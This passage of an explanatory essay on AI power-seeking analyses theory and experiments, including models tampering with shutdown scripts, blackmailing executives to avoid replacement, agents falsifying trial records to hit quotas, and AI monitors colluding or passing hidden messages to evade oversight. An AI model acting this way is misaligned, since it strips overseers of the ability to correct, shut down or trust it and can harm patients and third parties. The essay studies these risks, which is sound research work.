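The fourth assumption favours staying on, because an agent facing only unpleasant states might prefer to shut down. The second assumption is the most vulnerable to Thorstad's objection. He argues that as systems learn from a wider range of material, they become less likely to pick up strange goals. If so, the goals that fit the training are not equally likely, and n/(n + 1) shouldn't be used as a probability. The theorem still supports the weaker conclusion, which matters to evaluators, that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out resistance to shutdown in a new situation.

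### Testing language models

Nobody can calculate POWER for a language model working in the real world, since the formula requires a complete list of states and the best plan for every reward function. Researchers instead put systems in situations where gaining or keeping power would help, and record what the systems do.

Carlsmith describes an early case from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which OpenAI rewarded one team of AI agents for staying hidden and the other for finding them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barriers, and then to seize the ramps that the seekers used to climb over them, though OpenAI hadn't directly rewarded them for controlling these objects. The game shows that training can produce useful resource-gathering, but this behavior wasn't misaligned power-seeking because nobody had told the agents to leave the ramps alone.

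In a 2023 review, Rose Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system and judged the evidence for extreme forms of it concerning but inconclusive. Researchers study power-seeking in language models with text-adventure games, such as those in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, and with tests of specific behaviours.

One of these tests is InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. It gives a model a goal and checks whether the model adopts intermediate aims that nobody asked for. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The team wanted to know whether such behaviour is more common in models trained directly to achieve goals than in models trained on human ratings. However, when a test consists of a written scenario and a written reply, the model may only be describing what an AI system in the scenario would do.

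A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, recorded what models did when faced with a shutdown. Each model worked through simple problems on a computer and learned partway through that the machine was about to shut down. It could allow this or tamper with the shutdown script. Some models tampered with the script even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs in one set-up. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording and position of the instruction.

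Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined whether the models were protecting themselves or responding to conflicting instructions, since the prompt also told them to finish the problems. When the prompt clearly stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Under Carlsmith's definition, the original behaviour was an active effort to keep running, but it is doubtful whether a problem with the models' objectives caused it. The prompt's unclear priorities may have caused it instead. Even then, the tampering would be unwanted, and a developer would need to fix it.

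Reassuring answers are no easier to interpret. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that it could recognise the moral objection, but a model that can explain why an act is wrong might still do it while pursuing a goal with real tools. It might also have learned to avoid power-seeking only in situations that look like a test, like the system that learns to avoid only detectable lies.

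An evaluator can separate some of these explanations by running several versions of the same test. Suppose that an agent takes spare servers while analysing some data:

| Possible explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It thought it had permission | State plainly that the servers are off limits | It leaves them alone |
| It was acting out a story about a rogue AI | Remove the dramatic details and make the task routine | It stops taking them |
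| It took them by habit or mistake | Make extra servers useless for the task | It takes them just as often |
| It wanted what the servers made possible | Keep the prohibition, and vary how much the servers would help | It takes them more often when they help more |

The third test is less reliable for a system that values power for its own sake. Carlsmith notes that a system might come to do so if having power correlated with good performance in training. Such a system would also take useless servers, so the evaluator would need other evidence, such as whether the system hid what it had done.

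A single overall rate of power-seeking is hard to interpret without these comparisons because it depends on which scenarios the evaluator chose. The rate will be high if most scenarios leave the model no other way to finish its task. It is more informative to report how often the model had a workable alternative, how clearly the instructions forbade the act, and how the rate changed when the power became less useful.

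## Checking whether worse harm goes with more power-seeking

An evaluator can measure power-seeking carefully and still not know how much harm to expect from it. Many researchers think the worst AI failures will be those in which a system seeks power. A definition of catastrophe that requires power-seeking would exclude very little if they are right, but would exclude some of the largest disasters if they are wrong.

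It is easy to confuse three claims here:

- The worst harms require power-seeking.
- Power-seeking usually leads to severe harm.
- Failures that involve more power-seeking tend to do more harm.

The last claim can be true even if the other two are false. Suppose that an agency has classified 1,000 AI failures, with these invented results:

| | Severe | Not severe | Share that were severe |
|---|---|---|---|
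| The system sought power | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| The system didn't seek power | 8 | 972 | 0.8% |

A failure in these records is about 12 times as likely to be severe if the system sought power, so severe harm and power-seeking go together. But 8 of the 10 severe failures involved no power-seeking, and 18 of the 20 power-seeking failures weren't severe. A regulator who saw only the ratio might limit the definition of catastrophe to power-seeking systems and miss most of the severe failures.

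### Why the worst failures might be power-seeking ones

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Alexander Turner, who also led the work on the POWER formula, proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An optimal policy is the way of acting that best achieves a goal. Turner calls a goal aligned only if, for an agent that cares enough about the future, every optimal policy for that goal does what people want. So he judges goals by their effects on people, whereas Christiano judges a system by what it is trying to do.

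Turner uses "catastrophe" to mean roughly an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. He points out that anything could be a catastrophe for some imaginable agent. For example, if an agent valued only universes in which nobody had ever tied a shoe, a single tied shoe would make its goal impossible. But he thinks most catastrophes for humans would prevent many different agents from achieving many different goals.

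His argument has two steps. First, as long as people still control the future, their long-term prospects remain reasonably good, because with enough energy, time and skill they can build something better. Second, an agent realistically has an incentive to take that control away only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal. If both steps are right, an agent that pursues its goal well will cause a catastrophe only by seeking power.

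Turner explains the conflict with two imaginary agents, Ogre and Giant, both rewarded for gaining power. Most of Ogre's possible goals require resources that Giant is guarding, so Ogre can gain power by removing Giant. Most agents don't want power for its own sake, but they often need the same resources, so Turner expects the same competition between an AI system and people.

Power-seeking also removes the limit on harm that Carlsmith sees in other systems, which can use only the power they already have. For example, a power-seeking system can use stolen money to rent computers, then use the computers to get more money. There is no obvious point at which this must stop before the system controls everything it can reach or people defeat it.

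In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The estimate doesn't cover other kinds of AI failure, so we can't use it to tell whether they are more or less likely to be as bad.

### Exceptions to the conjecture

Turner himself lists several exceptions. If the best way to achieve an unaligned goal is to do nothing, the goal is useless to people but harmless. An "evil" goal, such as hurting people for its own sake, leads to catastrophe directly, and power is at most a means to it. An AI system could also mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war without seeking power.

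He replies that such agents can exist, but that when a catastrophic policy is the best way to achieve a goal, it tends to be best because it gains the agent power. So the conjecture is only about agents that pursue the wrong goal very well. It may not cover the grid accident, which could happen because a system pursues a reasonable goal badly. He also considers only a single capable AI system, not the effects of many people deploying similar ones.

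The conjecture's wording was also ambiguous. In the discussion under *Human values are complicated and fragile*, a reader compares it to the sentence "people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen". This is true, but they wouldn't necessarily live if they had oxygen. Similarly, even if power-seeking is the usual cause of catastrophe, other causes might take over if researchers removed it. The reader thought Turner meant the stronger claim that if an optimal policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is why. Only the stronger claim suggests that an agent with no incentive to seek power would be safe.

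The definitions are also somewhat circular. Turner describes power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and a catastrophe as the loss of people's ability to achieve theirs. A catastrophe is therefore a loss of human power almost by definition, so it is less surprising that the agents causing it would be the ones that take power. One commenter said that Turner's "catastrophe" seemed to be less about harm than about humans losing control. Turner answered that a powerful agent that helped people get what they wanted would not be a catastrophe in his sense.

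His reply shows that losing control differs from losing the ability to get what you want, but the second is still much closer to power than a death toll is. An accident that killed ten million people and left everybody else in charge of their future would far exceed California's and OpenAI's death thresholds. Turner might not count it as a catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. The conjecture therefore supports a definition based on humanity's long-term future more than one based on deaths or money.

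Turner later described a situation in which an unaligned agent would have no reason to seek power over people. He imagines a universe divided into two halves, with a person in one and an AI system in the other. The person gives the system a goal at the start, and after that neither half can affect the other. The total value is the sum of the value in each half. The system may still have the wrong goal and waste its half of the universe. But if it chooses actions by their effects, it gains nothing from harming the person, because it can't use anything in the person's half.

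Alignment is just as hard in this universe, but one of its main dangers is gone. Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking also depends on the agent's surroundings. Real systems share computers, money and energy with people, so the example isn't a realistic safety plan. But it gives evaluators a reason to record what a system could access, since the same goal could be harmless in a sealed test and dangerous if the system could use a company's bank account.

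### Power-seeking that does little harm

Seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to ruin everyone else. Thorstad, for example, wants money but wouldn't rob a bank for it. He adds that almost nobody tries to gain total control over humanity, partly because they expect to fail but also because most people find the idea unappealing.

He describes two ways a system's values could be wrong enough to make its power-seeking catastrophic. The system might care far too little about people losing control of their future, or it might value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that loss. A system with a smaller flaw might collect more resources than it should but still stop well before doing serious damage.

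One of his examples shows that an agent can hoard a useful resource and do no harm beyond getting a poor score in a game. Researchers trained the agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad says no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the flaw the catastrophe argument depends on. This is good evidence that power-seeking doesn't always lead to severe harm. It is weaker evidence about future systems, since many known cases come from very simple agents that couldn't have done much harm whatever goal they learned.

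### Severe harm without power-seeking

The case for requiring power-seeking is weakest for systems that start with a lot of power. Carlsmith's limit on harm is low for a chatbot but very high for an agent that runs a national electricity network. Such an agent can cause a disaster without seizing anything, because its owners have already given it control. Its mistakes can kill thousands of people before anyone intervenes, although it won't resist when someone does.

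Misuse could also cause a catastrophe without the model seeking power. For example, a criminal could use an obedient model to design a virus that causes a pandemic. The virus would keep spreading after people switched off the model, so the model's own power wouldn't limit the number of deaths. Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses closer analogies to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they multiply, though they lack such an AI's agency and intelligence. Misuse doesn't contradict Carlsmith's claim, which is about unintended AI behaviour, but it does contradict the broader claim that all the worst AI harms require power-seeking by an AI system.

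*Rogue AIs*, part of the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats systems that pursue goals against people's interests as a risk unique to AI, whereas the overview's other three sources of catastrophe also apply to many other high-risk technologies. That is a reason for AI researchers to specialise in rogue systems, but it doesn't mean rogue systems will do more harm than the other hazards.

A system can also cause great harm by pursuing an ordinary goal carelessly. The cancer scenario that Thorstad put to GPT-4o comes from a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of drugs. The system's goal is not to gain power. But it could do this to everyone only if it already had enormous power or gained it along the way. In the second case, the story fits Carlsmith's argument.

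In a smaller example, an agent did lasting damage without such power. Researchers trained it to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and it learned to chop as fast as possible. When they put it somewhere new, it kept chopping, with an axe it was supposed to have, until it had destroyed the forest.

### What agents did in text adventures

Pan and colleagues introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to measure how often agents behave badly to win. Its 134 text-based games contain more than 572,000 scenes, in which an agent reads a passage and chooses what to do next. Annotations record whether each choice earns points, gains power, harms other characters or breaks an ethical rule, such as not stealing. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only for reward were the best at achieving their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour.

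Because the benchmark scores power and harm separately, we can check whether they rise together. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested several agents on ten of the games, playing each game ten times with each agent. The power, harm and violation scores below are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100 on each. The language model was LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

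| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Harm to others | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for reward | 29.7% | 163.7 | 176.6 | 162.1 |
| Trained for reward, with a penalty for bad behaviour | 27.7% | 106.3 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 101.0 | 97.9 | 103.6 |
| Language model told to act ethically | 12.4% | 99.4 | 100.6 | 97.0 |

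The agent trained only for reward had by far the highest scores for both power and harm, and the apparent link between the two depends mostly on this agent. The penalised agent scored lower on both, but its penalty covered power-seeking, harm and immorality together, so the drop doesn't show that reducing one reduces the others. Among the other three agents, those with more power did less harm, but the differences are too small to mean much.

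The benchmark's scoring may also produce part of the link. The measures are totals over a whole game, so an agent that survives longer can collect more power and harm more people. One of the four kinds of power is influence over other characters' well-being, which overlaps with harming them. The harm score counts the scenes in which the agent made others worse off, without weighing how badly, so insulting a guard and burning down a village could each add one to the total.

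In a more informative test, Mujtaba and colleagues trained separate classifiers to recognise each kind of behaviour, and used them to steer agents towards or away from one kind at a time. They then calculated rank correlations, which measure whether agents that score higher on one behaviour also tend to score higher on another. Power-seeking had a strong positive correlation with killing, stealing, and physical and non-physical harm. Agents steered away from one of these behaviours often did less of the others.

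But agents that sought more power and killed more people tended to deceive and spy less. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest this is because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a worse one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. This pattern is a problem for anyone who uses deception as a sign of a severe failure.

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that power-seeking and violence go together in human-written stories. But writers like ambitious villains, so the pattern may not hold for an AI agent doing ordinary work, such as managing invoices.

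### Harm under threat and harm for a target

Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment study (2025) used scenarios closer to office work. It placed 16 models inside fictional companies where they faced the threat of replacement. In one scenario, the model could try to prevent its replacement by blackmailing an executive. In another, it could pass confidential information to a competitor.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports blackmail rates from 79% to 96% in the study. It also reports that models often disobeyed direct instructions not to do harm, and blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning. The range probably describes only the models that blackmailed most, because a follow-up by Gomez (2025) found an average blackmail rate of 38.73% across ten models on the same scenario.

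Gomez then gave the models the option of raising the matter through an externally run reporting channel. The blackmail rate fell by about 97%, to 1.21%. The channel didn't remove any tendency the models had to protect their positions, but it gave them a much less harmful way to act on it. The amount of harm therefore depended heavily on what other options a model had.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no completed blackmail in a small replication. It ran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four models, with two prompt styles and three attempts at each combination, for 48 runs in total. Every model refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space while still explaining their refusal.

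Newer models may behave better, or they may have learned to recognise a famous test. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios. The sample is also very small. With the standard prompt, each model was tested only three times on each scenario, and a model that would commit blackmail in a third of runs has about a 30% chance of refusing all three times.

These scenarios alone can't separate harm from power-seeking, because blackmail is both the harmful act and the model's way of avoiding replacement. Researchers also need cases in which a harmful act helps the model finish its task but gains it nothing else.

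*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides 40 scenarios in which an agent works in a simulated computer system with a performance target that it can't meet honestly, or can meet more easily by cheating. In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One agent decided without any evidence that these results might be typing errors and overwrote all 25.

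If this happened in a real hospital, patients could receive a treatment that was unsafe for them. But the agent met a quota using the access to records it already had, and it gained no money, computing power or protection from shutdown.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found intentional violations in between 0% and 62.8% of runs. Nine models had rates of at least 25%. When asked afterwards to judge their own records, seven of the eleven models with any violations called at least 82% of their violations unethical. This weakens Thorstad's reassurance that capable models understand why harmful shortcuts are wrong, because many of these models understood and took the shortcut anyway.

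In two similar tasks, the same models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when preparing an application to renew a research grant. Neither task required power-seeking, so something else must explain most of the difference, perhaps how the models interpreted their role. The benchmark uses invented scenarios chosen to create pressure, and other language models scored the results, so it doesn't measure how often such harm happens in practice. It does show that models can commit serious misconduct without seeking power.

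### Severity scales that assume the link

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI described a severity scale in March 2026 for monitoring its internal coding agents, with the highest level reserved for cases such as coherent scheming. This is a sensible way to decide which alerts an engineer should read first, because a system that schemes may do much worse later. But it would be a mistake to use the scores to test whether scheming does more harm.

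A severity scale that gives extra points for scheming or power-seeking can't be used to test whether either goes with worse harm, because the link is built into the scoring. Suppose one agent makes a secret plan and achieves nothing, while another carelessly destroys a hospital's records. If the first gets the higher severity score because it schemed, severity and scheming will rise together in the data regardless of the damage.

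Li and colleagues' severity scale has a similar problem with intent. It runs from 0 to 5, and they use the average score to measure the size of the harm. But only intentional violations can score 3 or more, and negligent acts get at most 2. An agent that negligently exposed a thousand patients to a dangerous drug would apparently score lower than one that intentionally falsified a minor safety log.

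Even so, their results show that a model can commit intentional violations less often than another and still have a higher average severity. Llama 4 Maverick committed intentional violations in 16.2% of runs (12 of 74) and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, but Llama's average severity was 1.68, more than twice GPT-5.5's 0.71. Even if all 12 of Llama's intentional violations had scored the maximum of 5, they would account for less than half of its total severity, so most of that total came from runs that the judges didn't classify as intentional violations.

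Scoring harm and power-seeking separately is better, but the choice of cases still matters. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They had a language model score each report separately for scheming and harm. They then kept the reports that scored at least 5 out of 9 for scheming and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026, none of them catastrophic.

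This sample can show whether the more serious schemes did more harm than the less serious ones, but not whether scheming is more harmful than ordinary error, because the team removed the ordinary errors. People may also be more likely to post about an incident if it hurt them. And scheming isn't the same as power-seeking, which the team lists as only one of several related behaviours. Some coding agents, for example, got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important work, but didn't gain lasting power.

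In the incident with the highest scheming score, 8 out of 9, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. It was trying to influence a person who controlled an important resource, which is a modest form of power-seeking. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report material harm to the maintainer and a threat to the software, but the harm was tiny compared with the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

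### Severity against power-seeking

The matplotlib agent is one of four cases that together show why a definition must test for each property separately. In the table below, severe harm means at least thousands of deaths.

| | The system doesn't seek power | The system seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | A programmer asks for numbered pages, and a coding agent builds an endlessly scrolling one | An agent shames a volunteer in public to get its code accepted |
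| Severe harm | An AI system mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war, as in Turner's example | AI systems gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently, as in Carlsmith's argument |

Both cases of limited harm happened, but both severe cases are hypothetical. The real cases show that minor harm doesn't require power-seeking, but no incidents show which severe failure is more likely. Until some do, a definition of catastrophe shouldn't require power-seeking. Researchers should record power-seeking separately, because a system that seeks power may do harm later even if it has done none so far.

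To find out whether harm and power-seeking rise together in real use, researchers would need a sample of failures chosen without regard to either. They could randomly select agent sessions from several companies and look for anything that went wrong. One group of raters would judge the harm from the results alone. Another would judge power-seeking from the agent's actions and reasoning, without seeing the damage. Both groups would need to know what access the agent had at the start, or they might attribute harm to power-seeking when the agent had simply been given more access.

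The sample would have to be large. If 10% of power-seeking failures were severe, as in the invented records, researchers would need 29 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe case. If 0.8% of the other failures were severe, they would need about 370. Including near misses would help if raters estimated how much harm each could have done, but those estimates would add uncertainty.

An experiment could test the cause more directly. Researchers could give an agent in the clinical trial scenario the chance to falsify the same 25 records, but vary whether doing so also gained it lasting power, such as a larger computing budget. If it falsified records more often when it gained power by doing so, the incentive would be increasing the harm. Researchers could then vary the agent's access and the number of patients at risk to see whether the effect grew with the stakes.

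Neither method could test the claim about human extinction, because researchers can't collect a sample of permanent takeovers. The nearest substitute is to repeat the experiment in secure simulations with more capable agents and wider access. If the harm from power-seeking grew much faster than the harm from mistakes, Carlsmith's argument about limits would look stronger. If both grew at the same rate, researchers would have less reason to treat power-seeking as a special source of catastrophe.

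## Defining failure when no single AI could take over

The takeover that Carlsmith fears is easiest to picture with one AI system that has become more powerful than everyone else. Developers might instead produce a multipolar setting, where there are many capable AI systems or owners and none can dominate the rest alone. An attempt by one system would probably fail there, but several systems might still take over together, or do enormous harm without taking over at all. A definition of catastrophe that covers only takeovers by a single system would therefore exclude most of what could go wrong.

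### When a takeover would make sense to an AI

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions under which an AI system would rationally try to take over the world:

- Agency: the system can make plans, choose between them and carry out the one it chose. Its behaviour really does come from planning, and a takeover is among the plans it considers.
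- Motivation: the system cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from stolen computing power.
- Incentives: all things considered, the system prefers its best plan for taking over to its best plan that leaves people in charge.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith applies similar conditions to other unintended power-seeking. He expects developers to build systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or come close, because companies want agents that can run long projects. He is much less sure about the incentives condition.

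Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how happy she is with her current life, how much she wants the money if she has to spend it on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. He admits that some of his earlier work left this calculation too vague.

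### The assumption that takeover is easy

Writers of the classic work on AI risk often avoid the calculation by imagining a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, with a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such an advantage in 2014 as a level "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith thinks the classic argument needs a slightly stronger assumption, that the system could take over very easily and by many different routes.

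A system that would almost certainly succeed in taking over can ignore the consequences of failure. Its objections to particular acts hardly matter either. A system that refuses to kill, for example, can look for a way to take over that avoids anything it counts as killing. It then needs only a slight preference for the world after a takeover to have a reason to attempt one.

In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI system has to make at least one paperclip, and it takes over the world to keep checking that it succeeded. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if a takeover has almost no downside for the system. If the attempt carried even a 1% chance that people would shut the system down and destroy its paperclip, leaving the world alone would look more attractive.

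Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast. But slightly weaker systems would already exist, inside the same company and at its rivals, and people could use them to monitor the strongest system and improve security. The strongest system might therefore need other AI systems to cooperate with it to take over. Carlsmith says the classic arguments have neglected this case.

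### Ten AIs that need six participants

An invented example shows how much the need for partners can change an AI system's incentives. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued obedience at 0.3. If it can act alone, it gains by trying whenever its chance of success is above 0.3.

Suppose ten systems have ten different goals, and a takeover needs at least six of the systems. A system that attempts a takeover then needs at least five of the other nine to join. Each system expects each of the others to join with probability 1/2, independently. Five or more joining is as likely as four or fewer, so the system's chance of success is exactly 0.5.

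A lone AI with the same 0.5 chance of success would try to take over. Here, though, at least six AIs would have to share the power. If they share it equally and each values power in proportion to how much it gets, each winner's share is worth at most 1/6, so trying is worth at most 0.5 × 1/6, or about 0.083. (The exact figure is 0.075, because some winning groups have more than six members.) Even if success were certain, trying would be worth at most 0.167, which is still less than the value of obeying.

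If the ten systems are copies with a single goal, they don't need to divide what they win. A successful takeover serves that goal whichever copies take part, so trying is again worth 0.5.

| Who is involved | Chance of success | Share for each winning goal | Value of trying | Better than obeying (0.3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | 0.5 | All | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ten AIs with ten goals | 0.5 | At most 1/6 | At most 0.083 | No |
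| Ten AIs with two goals, five AIs for each | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 | No |
| Ten copies with one goal | 0.5 | All | 0.5 | Yes |

The number of independent goals therefore matters more than the number of running systems. Suppose ten companies each used an AI agent, and all ten agents were copies of one supplier's model and shared an unintended goal. The companies would have little protection from one another's agents, even though a regulator who saw ten agents at ten companies might think that power was widely spread.

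People can also make obedience more attractive. If obedience were worth 0.6 instead of 0.3, even the ten copies would do better to obey at these odds. Carlsmith adds that anyone who predicts a coalition of AI systems has to explain why the systems would partner with each other when some might get a better deal by working with people.

### Whether copies would act as one

Copies of a model won't necessarily share a goal. Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power for itself, like the clones of a psychopathic egoist. Different models may also have similar faults if companies train them in similar ways. This makes it more likely that several would be willing to join a takeover, even if they had to share the power they gained.

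Copies that do share a goal might find it easy to predict each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong among groups of AI agents, describes an argument from decision theory along these lines. An agent facing a near-duplicate of itself can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so decide to cooperate. If all ten copies reasoned this way and decided to join, their chance of success would rise from 0.5 to 1.

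Current models are bad at predicting what their own copies will do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, share a score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself. The pair gain 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and lose 10 if he is wrong. Because the players haven't agreed what the light means, the best plan is to remove the wall for a certain net gain of 5 points.

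Pairs of different models scored well below 5, largely because each model chose its own code and treated it as the natural one. The results got worse when the researchers told the models they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information about the animal.

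The players couldn't talk to each other, and a single message in advance would have solved the problem. So the experiment suggests that identical copies may still need a way to communicate before they can act together. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) supports this. Each of two agents lacked the information for its partner's half of a task and could get it only through a shared memory store. Pairs running the model gpt-5-nano completed the task in 15 of 49 trials with the store and in none of 49 without it. Pairs running claude-sonnet-5 almost never succeeded even with the store, so a way to communicate doesn't guarantee coordination. An evaluator assessing whether ten copies could act together should check what they can all read and write, as well as their goals.

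### Three failures that don't require a takeover

Most interactions among AI systems have nothing to do with seizing the world. Hammond and colleagues sort the ways they can fail by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | The agents' goals | What people want from them | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Their actions don't fit together |
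| Conflict | Different, but partly overlapping | Cooperation | They miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
| Collusion | Often different | Competition | They cooperate at somebody else's expense |

This classification helps in writing a definition because the same act can be a success or a failure depending on the last two columns. Two delivery agents that share information about icy roads are cooperating as their owners and the public would wish, but they may be colluding if they share their planned prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies collusion in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation among the field's open problems.

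### Miscoordination

Agents can miscoordinate only if they want the same outcome, as teammates do when they win or lose together. If two agents want a prize that only one can have, they are in conflict instead.

A common cause is that agents follow different plans, each of which would work if everyone followed it. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the U.S., and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The models are old and the researchers built the clash into the training, so the result shows how such a failure happens but not how often to expect one.

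Newer models also coordinate poorly even when nobody has trained them to disagree. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible, but the agents often had to change the same parts of the code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features.

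The agents could message each other throughout. Their messages reduced clashes between their edits but didn't raise the success rate, because the agents ignored direct questions, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), an analysis of seven multi-agent systems attributed about 37% of failures to breakdowns of this kind, which it labelled "inter-agent misalignment". The label is misleading, because an agent that loses track of its partner's edits lacks information and may not have an unwanted aim.

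Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. The evidence so far is mixed. In the game with the light, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they spent more effort on reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues got better results with a simpler remedy, a short instruction telling all the players to avoid arbitrary codes. The players then consistently took the safe 5 points, but the same instruction made them too cautious in games where they could have worked out a code as they played.

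### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly enough to include overfishing as well as war and lawsuits. In each case, the parties' goals partly overlap, but they reach an outcome when they could have made at least one of them better off without making the others worse off.

Better communication may not help, because each agent can gain at the group's expense. *CollabSim* (2026) describes an investment game in which agents could double their own money for certain or put it into a group fund. In one failed run, the agents understood each other, but they said they preferred the certain gain, and so they all gave up the benefit of the fund.

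The damage can build up over repeated choices. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which 15 language models managed shared fish stocks, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. When one agent takes too much, the others often respond by taking more.

Conflict is the hardest of the three failures to fit into a definition based on a single system's intentions. If two companies want the same fishing ground, their agents will compete for it even if each agent is perfectly loyal to its own company.

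Training an agent to be more generous could also leave its owner worse off. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes earlier tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. Google's Gemini exploited players that cooperated. Such results would give owners a reason to choose the more ruthless agent, even if everyone would be better off with generous ones.

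### Collusion

Collusion usually means secret cooperation at the expense of a third party, such as two shops that agree to keep their prices high. AI systems may be able to collude without an agreement. If a pricing program's rival matches every price cut, the program can learn that cutting prices is unprofitable, and both programs may settle on high prices although neither owner asked for this.

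The best evidence of collusion in Hammond and colleagues' survey comes from real petrol prices, though the software that set them was much simpler than today's agents. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. A 2020 study found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in areas with two competing stations and by 9% across all areas with competition. Nobody observed the programs colluding, so the higher margins are indirect evidence, but customers paid more whether or not the programs colluded.

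Collusion can also defeat safety measures. Many companies plan to have one AI system check another's work. This fails if the checker cooperates with the other system. In Carlsmith's terms, a monitor that approves power-seeking it can recognise as harmful has joined a coordinated attempt to gain power, even if the two systems never exchange a message.

If AIs exchange messages, people may not be able to read them. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers asked one model to hide a message in innocent-looking text and another to decode it, while an equally capable model looked for hidden content. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 18% of the time. The models were following instructions, so the experiment measured their ability to collude in secret and is weak evidence about whether they would choose to.

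### When the owner asked for the power

Among competing agents, a good deal of power-seeking is exactly what the owners want. Carlsmith points out that an AI system can't run a company if it is averse to every kind of power-seeking, so developers need to make it averse only to the unintended kinds. Consider an invented agent that manages an online shop:

| What the agent does | Does the owner want it? | Who objects? |
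|---|---|---|
| Wins customers by cutting prices | Yes | Only the rival shops |
| Hires every delivery van in the city so that rivals have none | Perhaps | Rivals and their customers |
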